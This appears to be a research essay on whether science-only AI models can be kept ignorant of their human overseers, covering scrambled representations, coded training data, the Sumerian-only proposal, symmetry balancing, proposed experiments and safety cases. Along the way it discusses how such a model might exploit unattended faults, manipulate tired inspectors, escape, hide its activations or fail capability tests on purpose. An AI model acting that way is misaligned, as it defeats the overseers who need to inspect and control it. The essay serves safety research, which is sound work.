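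The overseers' advantage depends on how the model is deployed. If the model can write and run code, it could train other encoders on its data. If it also has a copy of its own weights, it could record its activations as an overseer would. Internet access would immediately give it the missing samples, and keeping people out of the training data would then achieve very little.

The last row is less one-sided than it looks. Training adjusts a science-only model's weights to improve its predictions, so the model can acquire a map without deliberately looking for one. If connecting a surname in the operator field to a sentence about somebody's role makes the next comment easier to predict, training will tend to build that connection. Training therefore acts as a search, with prediction accuracy as the check on the answer, though it can only find connections that the data support and that matter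 enough to the predictions.

The table also covers only recovery. Overseers who recover a good map still have to use it to understand what the model is doing, and the work on protein and chess models shows that much of this remains difficult. The model, however, may gain something useful without a map.

For example, suppose operators at the chemistry company restart a stalled pump within five minutes after 80% of daytime faults, but after only 70% of evening faults. The difference is the same as between the two coins, and a few hundred faults from each period would be enough to detect it. Learning it would improve the predictions of a model trained to predict when the pump will run again. The model could then predict when a fault is likely to go unattended for longer, without any concept of an operator or an evening. To exploit this, it would need much more, including a goal that the knowledge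 serves and some way to cause a fault. But the overseers' advantage in translation would not protect against this kind of use.

### Whether scientific data contain the human half

The case for isolation depends mainly on the first row of the table, because a translation map connects two halves and the model lacks the human one.

This argument is strong for a model trained on simulated structures, spectra and sensor readings. Blevins and Quigley found that such data carry marks of the people who produced them, but a preference for certain ring structures reveals very little about how those people think, and the data contain no language to translate. Adding metadata such as names, units and timestamps changes this only slightly.

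Papers and code, by contrast, contain plenty of ordinary English about people. In research articles, scientists explain why a problem matters, criticise earlier work, and thank technicians and funders. Software projects keep years of messages in which programmers report faults, apologise for them and argue about how to fix them. Even mathematics exercises often describe people sharing cakes or missing trains. A model trained on millions of such documents does not need zero-pair translation, because its data already contain both sides of the translation and many sentences that connect them. It will learn English as other language models do, but from a narrower range of text.

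A restricted model could also learn about the people who judge its work from code reviews and published peer reviews, although Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep a system from modelling them. In a code review, a programmer proposes a change, a colleague objects, and the programmer revises it until the colleague approves. Peer reviews follow the same pattern. A large archive of these exchanges would be good training data for predicting what a technically minded inspector will accept.

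A defender of isolation can reply that reading English is still a long way from understanding people well. Papers about catalysts contain little on fear, loyalty or persuasion. Rathi and Radford's models kept nearly all of biology and still did badly at medicine, so knowing a neighbouring subject doesn't automatically fill a gap. This seems right for stored knowledge, but it is less reassuring once the model is in use, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt. A model that reads English fluently could likewise use a description of its overseers from a careless user or a log file.

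The argument therefore depends on the training data. A model trained only on structures and measurements has no obvious source for the human half. A model trained on papers and code would have at least some of it, though developers might argue that it has very little. But without papers and code, the model would miss much of what scientists know, because that knowledge exists only in writing, and users couldn't ask it questions in English.

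As a middle course, developers might filter the papers token by token, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. Their classifier made mistakes on borderline terms even though medicine has a distinctive vocabulary. Traces of people in scientific prose are harder to separate from the science. Deleting the acknowledgements is easy, but a sentence such as "we were surprised to find that the yield fell" mixes a chemical result with a reaction to it. Someone would have to decide whether "surprised" is part of the science, and make millions of similar decisions.

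## Whether scrambling representations can stop the model and not the overseers

Developers who can't remove every trace of people might scramble what remains and give only the overseers the key. They could scramble the activations that overseers store, the space in which the model computes, or the training data. Most of the evidence comes from privacy research, where a customer sends scrambled vectors to an untrusted server. The comparison is imperfect because the server receives someone else's vectors, whereas a science-only model produces its own.

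### Rotating the stored activations

The simplest scheme applies the same secret rotation to every stored vector. Like the quarter turn between the two toy models, this changes the vectors but not the distances between them, so a method that matches two spaces by their distances works exactly as well as before. Dar's method learns a linear map, so a secret rotation only changes which map it has to learn. This follows from algebra, and the zero-pair experiments also support it, because separately trained encoders already have unrelated coordinates.

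A few known pairs also defeat the rotation. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) hid 192-dimensional text vectors behind a secret rotation and tried to find each one's original among 10,000 documents. The attack found none of them without pairs, 72% with 50 pairs and all of them with 100. That was fewer than the 192 pairs, one per dimension, needed to recover the rotation almost exactly.

Kurilenko's own scheme sorts the documents into groups and rotates most of each vector with a different key for each group. With one group, 32 known pairs were enough to identify over 90% of the test vectors from their rotated parts. With 256 groups, the attack needed about 8,000 pairs scattered at random, but an attacker targeting a single group still needed only about 35 pairs from it. Changing the keys also didn't hide which record was which, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged. With 64 groups,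 Kurilenko linked 99.6% of records across two releases by length alone.

Rotating stored activations doesn't hinder the overseers, because they can undo the rotation. But it does little to isolate a science-only model, which normally can't open the files. If the model has tools that could open them, denying it access is simpler and safer.

### Rotating the space in which the model computes

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, designed a transformer that can run entirely in a secretly rotated space. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights, giving *xW*ᵀ. If the input arrives rotated, as *xU*ᵀ, the customer replaces *W* with *Ŵ* = *OWU*ᵀ, where *U* and *O* are secret rotations. The layer then computes

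*xU*ᵀ*Ŵ*ᵀ = *xW*ᵀ*O*ᵀ,

which is the original output, rotated by *O*. The customer adjusts the next layer's weights to expect that rotation, and so on through the network. Apart from these adjustments, the design needed only a simpler way of rescaling vectors between layers. After pretraining, the models' perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text, was at most 2% higher than that of ordinary versions.

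In tests by Yukhimchuk and colleagues, the scheme worked against the server. Their attacks on ordinary models placed the right token among the ten best guesses more than 35% of the time, compared with at most 1.3% for the rotated models. But the server lacked the customer's private table for turning tokens into vectors, whereas the science-only model has its own table, and its weights already contain the matching rotations. They prove that a model rotated this way computes exactly the same function as before. It can therefore still infer anything about its operators that it could infer without the rotation, and no experiment on isolation is needed to settle this.

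### What noise and distortion cost

To change the distances, developers have to add noise or bend the space. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the usual noise defence, which replaces a vector *f*(*x*) with

*f*(*x*) + λ*z*,

where *z* is random Gaussian noise and λ sets its strength. The researchers who proposed it argued that a little noise would stop an attacker from reconstructing the text without doing much harm to search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) challenges this with a network that learns to remove noise from noisy vectors alone, so the attacker needs no clean examples.

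Kurilenko measured the trade-off using differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a release can reveal about any one record. A lower privacy parameter means stronger protection and more noise. With the parameter at 1, search quality was at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unprotected vectors. With the parameter at 512, search quality was still at most 0.062. In a space of 384 dimensions, the noise at that setting is about 1.4 times as long as the vector. Yet an attacker with clean copies could match at least 96% of the noisy vectors to their originals.

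Noise therefore ruined search at much lower levels than were needed to hide the records, probably because ranking search results depends on small differences between similar documents, while matching a record to its own original is much easier. In a science-only model, overseers would want the opposite, with noise hiding the faint patterns left by people and preserving the strong patterns of chemistry. But rare chemistry is also faint, so noise could hide it too. And if a faint pattern improves the model's predictions, training can strengthen it until it stands out from the noise, though this argument is untested.

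Bending the space can seem to hide text with much less harm to search. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) uses a learned transformation to disguise text vectors, then attacks them with an existing tool for reconstructing text. ROUGE-L, a score out of 100 for how much of the original word sequence the reconstructions preserve, fell to between 16% and 30% of its original value, while search found only about 1% fewer of the relevant documents. However, the attack didn't include a step to undo the transformation. In one comparison, even a linear transformation brought ROUGE-L down from 77 to 19, slightly lower than the largest network did. An attacker who can find a linear map could probably reverse much of that protection. *ALGEN* (2025) supports this suspicion, reporting that a linear map fitted on 30 leaked pairs of texts and vectors is enough for reconstructions with a ROUGE-L above 20.

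A smooth, reversible distortion also fails against Syrota and colleagues' method, which measures distance by how much the decoded output changes. The distortion moves the vectors but does not change the decoded outputs. The distortion would obstruct methods that use straight-line distances, including many that overseers use, but the overseers could reverse it with the key.

*TextCrafter* (2025) states the aim of such defences formally. The protected vector must make the attacker's reconstruction worse while giving the same result on the intended task. Privacy researchers can pursue both aims because the attacker and the legitimate user are different parties. In a science-only model, the network that does the chemistry is also the party that developers want to keep ignorant. Scrambling its activations can't separate the two roles if the chemistry and the inference about people depend on the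 same information. (A model that learned to disguise its own activations would pose the opposite problem, since it would deprive the overseers of information that it could still use.)

### Coding the training data

Developers could instead replace every word or symbol in the training data with a secret code. If the code is one-to, so that each word always gets its own symbol, a model trained from scratch should learn just as much as before. Token numbers are arbitrary and the vectors that represent them start out random, so it makes no difference whether "pump" is token 412 or token 9,007. The model would still learn which symbols appear before someone restarts a pump.

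The code could still help if ordinary text reached the model later. If a user pasted in an email about the operators, the model would receive a string of unfamiliar symbols. Kim and Kang (2026) tested a related arrangement in *AlienLM*, fine-tuning existing language models to work in a coded vocabulary. The models kept over 81% of their usual performance on average. Most of the loss presumably comes from retraining models that had learned ordinary text first, so a model trained on the code from the start might avoid it.

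Kim and Kang also reported that attackers recovered fewer than 0.22% of the coded tokens. Later that year, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) recovered most of the text with a stronger attack, described in *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs*. They treated the coded stream as an unknown language, training one set of word embeddings on it and another on public text. They then matched the 2,000 most frequent symbols on each side by their distances, fitted a rotation to those matches, and refined it over five rounds using pairs of symbols that were each other's nearest neighbours.

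The text reconstructed from AlienLM's code had a ROUGE-L between 90 and 99.6, depending on the dataset and vocabulary. A code that replaced every token with a random vector protected the text no better. In these tests, the coded and public texts were halves of the same dataset, which made the attack easier, but the attack also scored above 80 when they came from different general collections. About two million coded tokens were enough for the attack to work. An older attack that matched symbols by frequency alone had done far worse on another code of this kind.

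Li and colleagues' attack still needed plain text on the same subject as the coded text. When the coded text was software, ROUGE-L was 4.9 with a general web collection as the plain text and 99.1 with public software. A science-only model has plenty of coded text but no plain text to compare it with, so it can't run this attack while contained. If it gained access to the internet or a large English archive, it could easily break a one-to-one code.

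Li and colleagues say that their attack may not work if one word can have many codes. The hypothetical chemistry company could do this in its operator field by giving Okafor a new random number in every record. The model could no longer use the field to link Okafor's records, while overseers with the key could. But the model also couldn't use the field to learn that Okafor's samples tend to come out slightly too concentrated, and correct for that. And because Blevins and Quigley could often recognise a laboratory from its molecules, the model might still group many of the records correctly.

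The company could also multiply all its pressures by a secret constant. The gas law *pV* = *nRT* would still hold, with a different value for the gas constant *R*, so the model could learn the physics and overseers could convert its answers back. This would remove labels such as "bar", but not every sign of human choice. If operators usually set an instrument to 25, 50 or 75 degrees, those settings would still be evenly spaced after the temperatures were rescaled.

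Removing timestamps would hide the most obvious sign of the working week, but the temperature readings may still show the laboratory cooling every weekend when the heating goes off. If the company keeps the time since the last calibration, which the model needs to correct for drift, two-day gaps will appear there too. These points about units and timestamps come from reasoning about how such logs work, and no experiment has tested them yet.

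### A scientist AI that reads only Sumerian

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024) proposes a more elaborate kind of coding. Developers would translate a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, train a scientist AI on nothing else, and keep it in a secure environment. A less capable model, the reporter, would translate its answers into English only if they concerned medical research. People could communicate with the scientist AI only through the reporter.

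Variengien claimed that the scientist AI would have to trick the reporter before it could manipulate anyone. He also claimed that if it escaped, it would have more difficulty manipulating people online and would leave conspicuous traces in Sumerian. He didn't insist on Sumerian, and offered the scheme as something to think about more than as a finished plan. The AI would still learn about people from the translated papers, so the scheme would limit its communication rather than its knowledge.

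Unsupervised translation challenges the second benefit. Yin and colleagues matched English sentences to Chinese ones almost perfectly without known pairs, and Jha and colleagues translated between the vectors of different text encoders. An escaped AI with internet access would have its own Sumerian text and plenty of English text on the same scientific subjects. It would hardly need a method that works without known pairs, because numerals and chemical formulas would look the same in both languages and Sumerian dictionaries already exist. Training the AI in an invented secret language would remove the dictionaries but leave most of the other clues. Nobody has tested this on a model trained only in Sumerian, but the translation problem looks easier than some that researchers have already solved.

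Commenters on *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* worried more about the overseers. Translating the model's written reasoning loses detail, and one commenter thought this loss probably outweighed the benefits. Another suggested Welsh as a cheaper alternative, but someone replied that even small modern languages have online communities that an AI could exploit. Others pointed out that mathematical notation would bypass the language barrier, and that an AI with superhuman physics could be dangerous without reading any human language. The scheme therefore makes the model harder to inspect, and its main barrier stops working once the model has access to enough English.

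### Making several translations fit equally well

Every scheme so far leaves the correct translation as the one that fits best. A more promising idea is to make several wrong translations fit just as well. Under Syrota and colleagues' symmetry theorem, each symmetry of the data gives one translation that fits. If developers balanced the data so that it had a thousand symmetries, a party without known pairs would have a thousand equally good translations. Overseers could use known pairs to find the correct one.

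A test on artificial data supports the principle. When Syrota and colleagues spread points evenly over a sphere, their zero-pair search stayed far from the correct rotation however many points it used. With three unequal clusters, which have no symmetry, it came within five degrees of the correct rotation. The mirrored faces showed that an accidental near-symmetry can cause the same confusion in trained models. None of these experiments used deliberately balanced training data, so what follows about a science-only model is inference from the theorem.

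Someone's pattern of friendships may identify them in a social network even without names, so privacy researchers have protected these networks by adding symmetry. *Improving Privacy in Graphs Through Node Addition* (2019) describes a defence called *k*-automorphism, which adds fake friendships until each person's position in the network is structurally identical to those of at least *k* − 1 others. According to *Anonymizing Social Graphs via Uncertainty Semantics* (2014), this protects against any attack that uses structure alone. The drawback is the number of fake friendships required. *kt-Safety* (2022) notes that creating the symmetry with the fewest fake friendships is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for every large network.

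*Preventing active re-identification attacks on social graphs via sybil subgraph obfuscation* (2020) found a gap in the usual definition of *k*-automorphism. Its example is a network of seven people with a symmetry that swaps six of them and leaves the seventh in place. The seventh is the only one with exactly two friends, so anyone who knows how many friends that person has can identify them. The same problem would arise in training data. Balancing two kinds of solvent would not hide "operator" if the symmetry left "operator" in place. The symmetry has to swap "operator" with something else in the data that behaves exactly the same way.

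Suppose the chemistry company codes daytime as A and evening as B, so the restart rates from the earlier pump example become 80% under A and 70% under B. The company then adds records for an invented second pump, with the rates reversed. Swapping A with B and the real pump with the invented one leaves the data unchanged, so the data alone isn't enough to tell which code means daytime. An overseer can find out by checking a clock when a single record is made.

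As before, the model can use the difference between the rates without knowing that B means evening, so the invented pump blocks recovery but leaves a crude form of use. To prevent that use, the company would have to make both rates equal, at 75% for example, and the model would then lose a real pattern that helps predict when a pump will run again. The invented pump would also have to keep producing records after deployment, because otherwise the live logs would show which pump was real.

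### How easily the symmetry breaks

One stray anchor can undo the company's arrangement. Suppose a record from the first pump under B includes a comment about everyone having gone home. A model that could read the comment would be able to link B to evening, and would then also know which pump has the lower rate in the evening. More complicated symmetries need more anchors, though by the earlier count six well-placed ones would be enough even for a perfectly even five-dimensional cloud.

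Developers could make the data more resistant by creating many independent swaps. Twenty swaps would allow 2²⁰ matchings, about a million. If a stray trace resolved one swap, about half a million matchings would remain, while overseers could resolve all twenty swaps with 20 well-chosen pairs. Kurilenko's separate keys limit the damage from a leaked pair in much the same way.

Independent swaps, however, remove a lot of information about relationships. Suppose two technicians can be swapped, and two instruments can be independently swapped, without changing any distances. The four distances between a technician and an instrument must then all be equal, so the data can't show that one technician usually runs a particular instrument. Each additional independent swap removes more relationships of this kind.

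The balance must also be very precise. A 51-to-49 split is two standard errors from even after 10,000 records, and so is a 50.1-to-49.9 split after a million. A slight imbalance would help only a party that knew which side should be larger, but someone with a sample of ordinary human data might know that. Adding an exact mirrored copy of every record would avoid the problem better than collecting roughly equal numbers. Even then, training starts from random weights and processes the records in some order, so the trained model's representations might be less symmetric than its data.

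Developers could use some symmetries in chemistry to scramble the data with almost no loss of accuracy. For example, they could add the mirror image of every molecule, as long as they also mirrored any protein it binds to, because the forces between the atoms would be practically the same. If they mirrored only the drug and kept the original protein, many of the added records would be false, since a drug and its mirror image often bind differently. But mirroring both would hide only which molecules are left-handed. To hide the operators, developers would have to invent records in which faults, delays and repairs happen in ways they never did, and a model trained on those records may make worse predictions about the instruments.

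## Tests that would show whether a science-only model can relate its concepts to human ones

How thoroughly developers need to clean or scramble scientific data depends on how much a model can do with the traces that remain. Researchers could measure this by training many small models on data with different traces, then testing whether each model can link its concepts to human ones without an outside algorithm.

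### A dose test with two languages

The closest existing experiment concerns human languages. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, with 60 billion tokens of each language. About 2% of the documents contained both languages. For each language pair, they trained one model on all the documents, one without the mixed documents, and two with only one kind of mixed document put back.

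Removing the documents that mixed languages lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Restoring only the documents that contained a passage and its translation, about 0.3% of the whole collection, raised the score to 20.2. Restoring instead the documents that mixed the languages without translating anything raised it only to 12.4.

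Yet the models trained without mixed documents still connected the two languages. In a middle layer, the nearest of 3,000 foreign sentences was the correct translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the models trained on everything. For single words, the figures were 55.1% and 68.7%.

So a network with a large sample of each language can link them coarsely with very few known pairs. This is a warning for anyone who trains a science-only model on papers and code. It also seems to conflict with Doshi and colleagues' finding that invented languages came to share coordinates only when the training data mixed them. But French and English share an alphabet, numerals and many names, which can serve as anchors, and an automatic filter will have missed some documents that mix the two. A model trained on molecules and instrument logs has far fewer than 60 billion tokens of human language,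 so a test of isolation has to vary the amount of human material as well as the number of known pairs.

### Training the models

The science data could combine public collections of molecules with logs from a simulated laboratory, in which invented staff work shifts, restart pumps and leave comments in control scripts. Researchers would know who was present when each record was made and could control which traces of the staff reach the model. But invented staff are simpler than real ones, so the test of use described below needs recorded human behaviour.

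| Training data | Tokens about people | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules and logs | None intended | The science-only model |
| Molecules and logs with traces | 50,000, 500,000, 5 million or 50 million | Finds the dose at which a link appears |
| Research papers | Many, in unknown amounts | Tests the more useful kind of science-only model |
| Ordinary text | Most of the data | Reference for similarity |
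| Molecules, logs and ordinary text | About half of the data | Checks that the questions are answerable |

Each model would train on 50 billion tokens, except the last, which would train on 50 billion tokens of science and another 50 billion of ordinary text. The doses would range from one token in a million to one in a thousand. At each dose, researchers would train two models. One model's training data would keep every comment in its original log, and the other's would put the same comments in separate documents. Comparing the two models would separate the effect of having some human language from the effect of having it next to the science.

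*Double Trouble* (2026) has good controls for this kind of comparison. It compares bilingual models with English-only models that have the same design and were trained on the same amount of English, sometimes on the same documents and sometimes on different ones. Likewise, the models with traces should get the same science as the model without them, except for the few neutral records that the traces replace.

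Three random starts for each condition would make 36 models. At the training speed that Shao and colleagues report, training them at 1.35 billion parameters each would take about 84,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Their own 12 models, which trained on more tokens each, took about 74,000.

Keeping the zero dose at zero would be difficult. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages with no deliberate translations, but its data still contained small amounts of parallel text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents with signs of a later date, but the model still knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated modern documents and later introductions to old books can cause such leaks.

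The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could also leak information about human language into a science-only model. Gupta (2026) trained a model on scientific papers with a tokenizer compatible with LLaMA, a general language model. A vocabulary built from ordinary text has single tokens for many common words, so it contains some of this information before training starts. Researchers could avoid this by having every model read raw bytes, though the sequences would be longer.

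### Similarity, naming and the model's own answers

To measure similarity, researchers would give log extracts to the science-only model and one-sentence descriptions of the same events to the text model. They would choose which layers to compare before the test, and shuffle the pairs to find the score expected by chance. Molecules and their descriptions would need a separate score, because a combined score would mostly reflect chemistry. Giving the science-only model English sentences would be a mistake, because Edamadaka and colleagues found that models represent inputs very similarly when those inputs are unlike their training data.

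For the naming test, researchers would fix a list of perhaps 100 concepts before training, half about chemistry and half about people, such as "nobody is in the room" or "this technician is new". Overseers would get 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled records per concept and then identify which new records involve that concept. With no labels, they would have to rely on a translation map.

A classifier trained on 1,000 labels might learn to detect "nobody is in the room" from the logs themselves, even if the model doesn't represent it. The overseers' score should therefore count only their improvement over a classifier trained on the raw logs with the same labels.

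Testing the model itself takes more care, because learning a label is much easier than translating between the model's concepts and human ones. A model given ten records marked "Saturday" may well recognise an eleventh without knowing what a Saturday is. The questions should therefore be about concepts for which the model has had no labels.

Suppose researchers label some records as Saturday, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, then show the model three unlabelled records, from a Thursday, a Friday and a Sunday, and ask which one is "Sunday". A model that knows only the labels has a one-in-three chance of being right, but one that has learned from comments that people are off on both Saturday and Sunday can choose the record from the quiet day. The names "Saturday" and "Sunday" also look alike, which could help the model guess, so researchers would replace each name with a random code, used consistently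 in the training data and the questions.

The model would get 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 anchors, either in its prompt or through further training. Both routes are necessary because Treutlein and colleagues' models inferred hidden cities from training examples but did badly when the examples were in the prompt. If an anchor takes 40 tokens, 1,000 anchors would take 40,000, but Shao and colleagues' models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The 1,000-anchor test would therefore need models with a much longer context, or would have to use only further training.

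Researchers should score the probability that the model gives to each option instead of having it write an answer, because a written test would partly measure whether the model understood what kind of answer to give. When asked to translate into German, the models trained without mixed documents produced German in only 43.6% of cases, compared with 86.6% for those trained on everything. Researchers would need about 1,400 questions per condition to detect a rise from 33% to 38% correct with reasonable reliability.

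### Controls

Researchers should run all three tests on an untrained network of the same design, since architecture alone can produce high similarity scores. They should also ask the science-only model the same kind of question about solvents, whose names and properties both appear in its data. If it fails on solvents too, its failure on weekdays may only mean that it can't use a prompt.

Shuffled anchors contain the same records and labels, paired at random. If the model does as well with these as with the correct pairs, it has learned only the format of the questions from the anchors.

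The researchers would train another model on logs with each column shuffled separately, which destroys the relations between values. Every temperature and operator code would appear as often as before, but restarts would no longer follow faults. Anything this model could still do would come from how often values occur, rather than from patterns in how people behave.

The last control is an outside translation algorithm. GeoWarP is suitable because Schnaus and colleagues used the same settings in all their experiments, so nobody would have to tune it with pairs the model lacks.

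To have the same information as the model, the algorithm should receive the model's vectors for the logs, the anchors, and vectors for the human fragments from a small encoder trained only on those fragments. Researchers would then run it again with vectors from the full text model, which overseers could use. The difference between the two runs would measure how much lacking the human half holds the model back. If the restricted run succeeds where the model fails, the traces contain a link that the model didn't find. If the restricted run fails, a better algorithm might still succeed.

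### Predicting what people choose

A model could pass the weekday questions and still be unable to predict anyone's behaviour. Gambles are a convenient test of that ability because researchers can write them entirely in numbers and have large records of what people chose.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) ran a similar test in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*. They trained a network with about 10 million parameters on a million equations such as 0.5\*100=+50, the calculation that gives a gamble's expected value (its average payoff). The equations contained no human choices. They then fitted a regression on the network's vectors for pairs of gambles to predict how often people had chosen each gamble in choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 such pairs.

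| What the prediction used | Variation in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Vectors from the trained network | 70.8% |
| Vectors from a network trained on answers with random signs | 61.4% |
| Prospect theory, a leading psychological theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Vectors from an untrained network | 21.0% |

A regression trained on thousands of human choices predicted people's choices better than a leading theory did, using representations of the numbers from a network that had learned only arithmetic. This shows what someone with human data could extract from the network, but not that the network itself can predict a choice.

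A regression on the vectors of LLaMA-3-70B, a general language model, explained 66.2% of the variation. When Zhu and colleagues described the gambles to the model in words and asked it to choose, the probabilities it gave explained only 14.2%.

The equations also contained traces of human data, because the researchers had matched their probabilities and amounts to those people meet in real life, using English phrases about probability and debits from British bank accounts. The matching made little difference, since a network trained on evenly spread numbers explained 69.3%.

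To test whether the model itself can use the shared representations, researchers would leave out the regression. They would show it gambles as numbers, along with 0 to 1,000 recorded choices, and have it predict what share of people took each option. The most informative problems are those where most people prefer the option with the lower expected value. For example, many people would take a certain 70 over an 80% chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 80 on average. Researchers would then check whether a model trained with traces predicts such cases better than one trained without them, given the same recorded choices.

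For the model trained on research papers, a harder version could ask which of two papers a peer reviewer accepted.

### What each outcome would mean

Before training, researchers should define what counts as a gain. For overseers, it might mean that, with 100 labels per concept, they identify concepts about people better than the classifier on raw logs does and better than they could with an untrained network. For the model, it might mean scoring higher than it does with shuffled anchors and higher than the model without traces.

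| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overseers gain and the model does not | Shared representations help inspection without undoing isolation, at the doses tested. The model trained on both science and ordinary text must have passed, or the questions may be too hard. |
| Both gain | The traces are enough to form a link. The lowest dose at which the model gains shows how clean the data must be. |
| Neither gains | The traces may have taught the model nothing about people, or the tests may be too weak. Good results on the chemistry questions would favour the former. |
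| Only the model gains | The model uses knowledge that the overseers' tools miss, so an empty search is no evidence of ignorance. |

The outcome may depend on how much text about people is in the training data. For example, neither the overseers nor the model might gain at 50,000 tokens, only the overseers at 5 million, and both at 50 million. The worst case is a range in which only the model gains, because developers who relied on inspecting the model to check their data cleaning would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

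A high similarity score would be evidence that shared concepts exist, but it wouldn't settle which outcome applies because it doesn't show that the model can work out how its concepts correspond to human ones. The result of the test of use should also be reported separately, since a model might predict choices from numerical patterns while failing every question about human concepts.

### Models and data that already exist

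Some parts of the programme need no new training. O'Brien and colleagues have released their data and their models trained with and without filtering, and researchers could use the biology missing from the filtered models as a stand-in for knowledge about people. They would give these models a few biological terms paired with descriptions, then ask about terms that weren't among the pairs.

Levine and colleagues ran a test of this kind in which the missing subject was programming. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions in the prompt and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, the 13-billion-parameter model was shown a function that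 shifted each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

A few examples can therefore give a model some ability in a subject that its training data left out. However, Python borrows English words such as "return", so these models had familiar words to build on that a model of molecules would lack. talkie-lm's release page, *talkie 13b*, includes the largest model's modern counterpart, trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers should use the version without chat training, because the developers used modern Claude models to train the chat version. They could also search the training data for the documents that leaked information about the United Nations, which would give a rough natural measure of how many traces it takes to teach a fact.

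Gupta's model has 1.36 billion parameters and was trained on about 52 billion tokens, mostly from papers in mathematics, computer science and physics. According to its description, pretraining used only papers in LaTeX format, but the accompanying data list includes OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, at the same stage. Anyone using the model to test isolation would first need to establish whether pretraining included those web pages.

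*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) used even narrower training data. It trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on worked solutions in either mathematics or programming, without first training them on ordinary text. The solutions alone taught the models enough language to produce coherent, readable reasoning in their own subject, but the models failed when tested on the other subject. This mildly supports isolation, since the models' ability didn't carry over even to a neighbouring subject, but failing a programming test doesn't show that a model learned nothing about programming.

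The molecule collections that Edamadaka and colleagues used could supply much of the chemistry data, and ChEBI-20 could supply the written descriptions. Choices13k is ready for the test of use. There doesn't seem to be a set of matched science-only models with measured amounts of human traces, or any study that has made all three measurements on the same models.

### Whether small models can stand in for strong ones

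A model with a billion parameters may fail to use a trace that a much stronger one could. Running the programme at several sizes would give some idea of how this ability changes with scale. *DataDecide* (2025) is a useful template. It trains models at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text, and tests how often results from small models correctly predict which of two collections will produce the better large model.

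For isolation, the most useful trend is how the dose needed for a given score changes with model size. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters starts to answer the weekday questions when one token in 10,000 is about people, and the dose needed falls tenfold each time the model gets ten times larger. A model with 1 trillion parameters would then need only one such token in 10 million. Developers who had cleaned their data to one such token in a million, thinking the small model's result gave them a hundredfold margin, would be ten times over the limit.

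Nobody knows whether the necessary dose falls that fast, or at all. Filtering worked better on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, which is encouraging, but those models didn't have to work out the missing subject from traces. Larger models were better at learning Python from examples, and GPT-4 inferred hidden facts better than GPT-3.5. A trend measured up to a billion parameters also might not hold for larger models. Strong models reason at length before they answer, which might let them combine clues that small models don't.

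Researchers can extrapolate more reliably from the simulated laboratory because they know the rules that generated its data. They can calculate how well an ideal reasoner could answer each question from the logs, traces and anchors alone. If two shifts are exactly interchangeable in the data, no model of any size can identify which one is called "night". If the ideal reasoner would be right 90% of the time and the small model only 35%, the small model's failure is weak evidence that a stronger one would fail.

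So a failure caused by missing information should persist in stronger models, while one caused by limited ability may not. Researchers could include both kinds of question and report the results separately. But even the ideal score depends on what the reasoner already knows. A very capable model trained on real biology might work out that evolved animals need sleep and use this to guess which shift is "night". Calculating the ideal score would mean accounting for such background knowledge, and nobody can list all of it for a real scientific dataset.

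## What a safety case based on isolation can claim

Nobody has run the tests that would show what a science-only model can do with stray traces, but a developer might still want to train one and defend that decision in a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a definition from a British defence standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a chemistry model that answers questions from ten engineers therefore doesn't cover the same model with access to a web browser.

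*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers have to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. Six British industries already use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI as nascent.

### Arguments from inability

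Isolation mostly supports an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an argument that the system couldn't do a certain harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument is only that the system can't do it with the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the system reliably won't do it, even though it could.

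Suppose the hypothetical chemistry company wants to show that its model can't manipulate its inspectors. Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a red team (people who look for ways to make the system cause harm) first lists how the model might try, such as by presenting a flawed catalyst so that a tired inspector approves it. The team then designs proxy tasks that are safer to test. A model that fails these tasks should be unable to carry out the real strategy. One such task might be to predict which of two reports an inspector will accept. In case the model failed on purpose or for lack of practice, the developers fine-tune it on examples of the task and test it again. They must also argue that the model will stay incapable during use and that the red team didn't miss an easier strategy.

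Fine-tuning a science-only model on records of what inspectors accepted gives it information about people, so a model that passes afterwards may have learned the skill from the test. The company would have to fine-tune a copy, delete it afterwards, and report how many inspection decisions the copy needed. A count of 100,000 would be much more reassuring than a count of 50.

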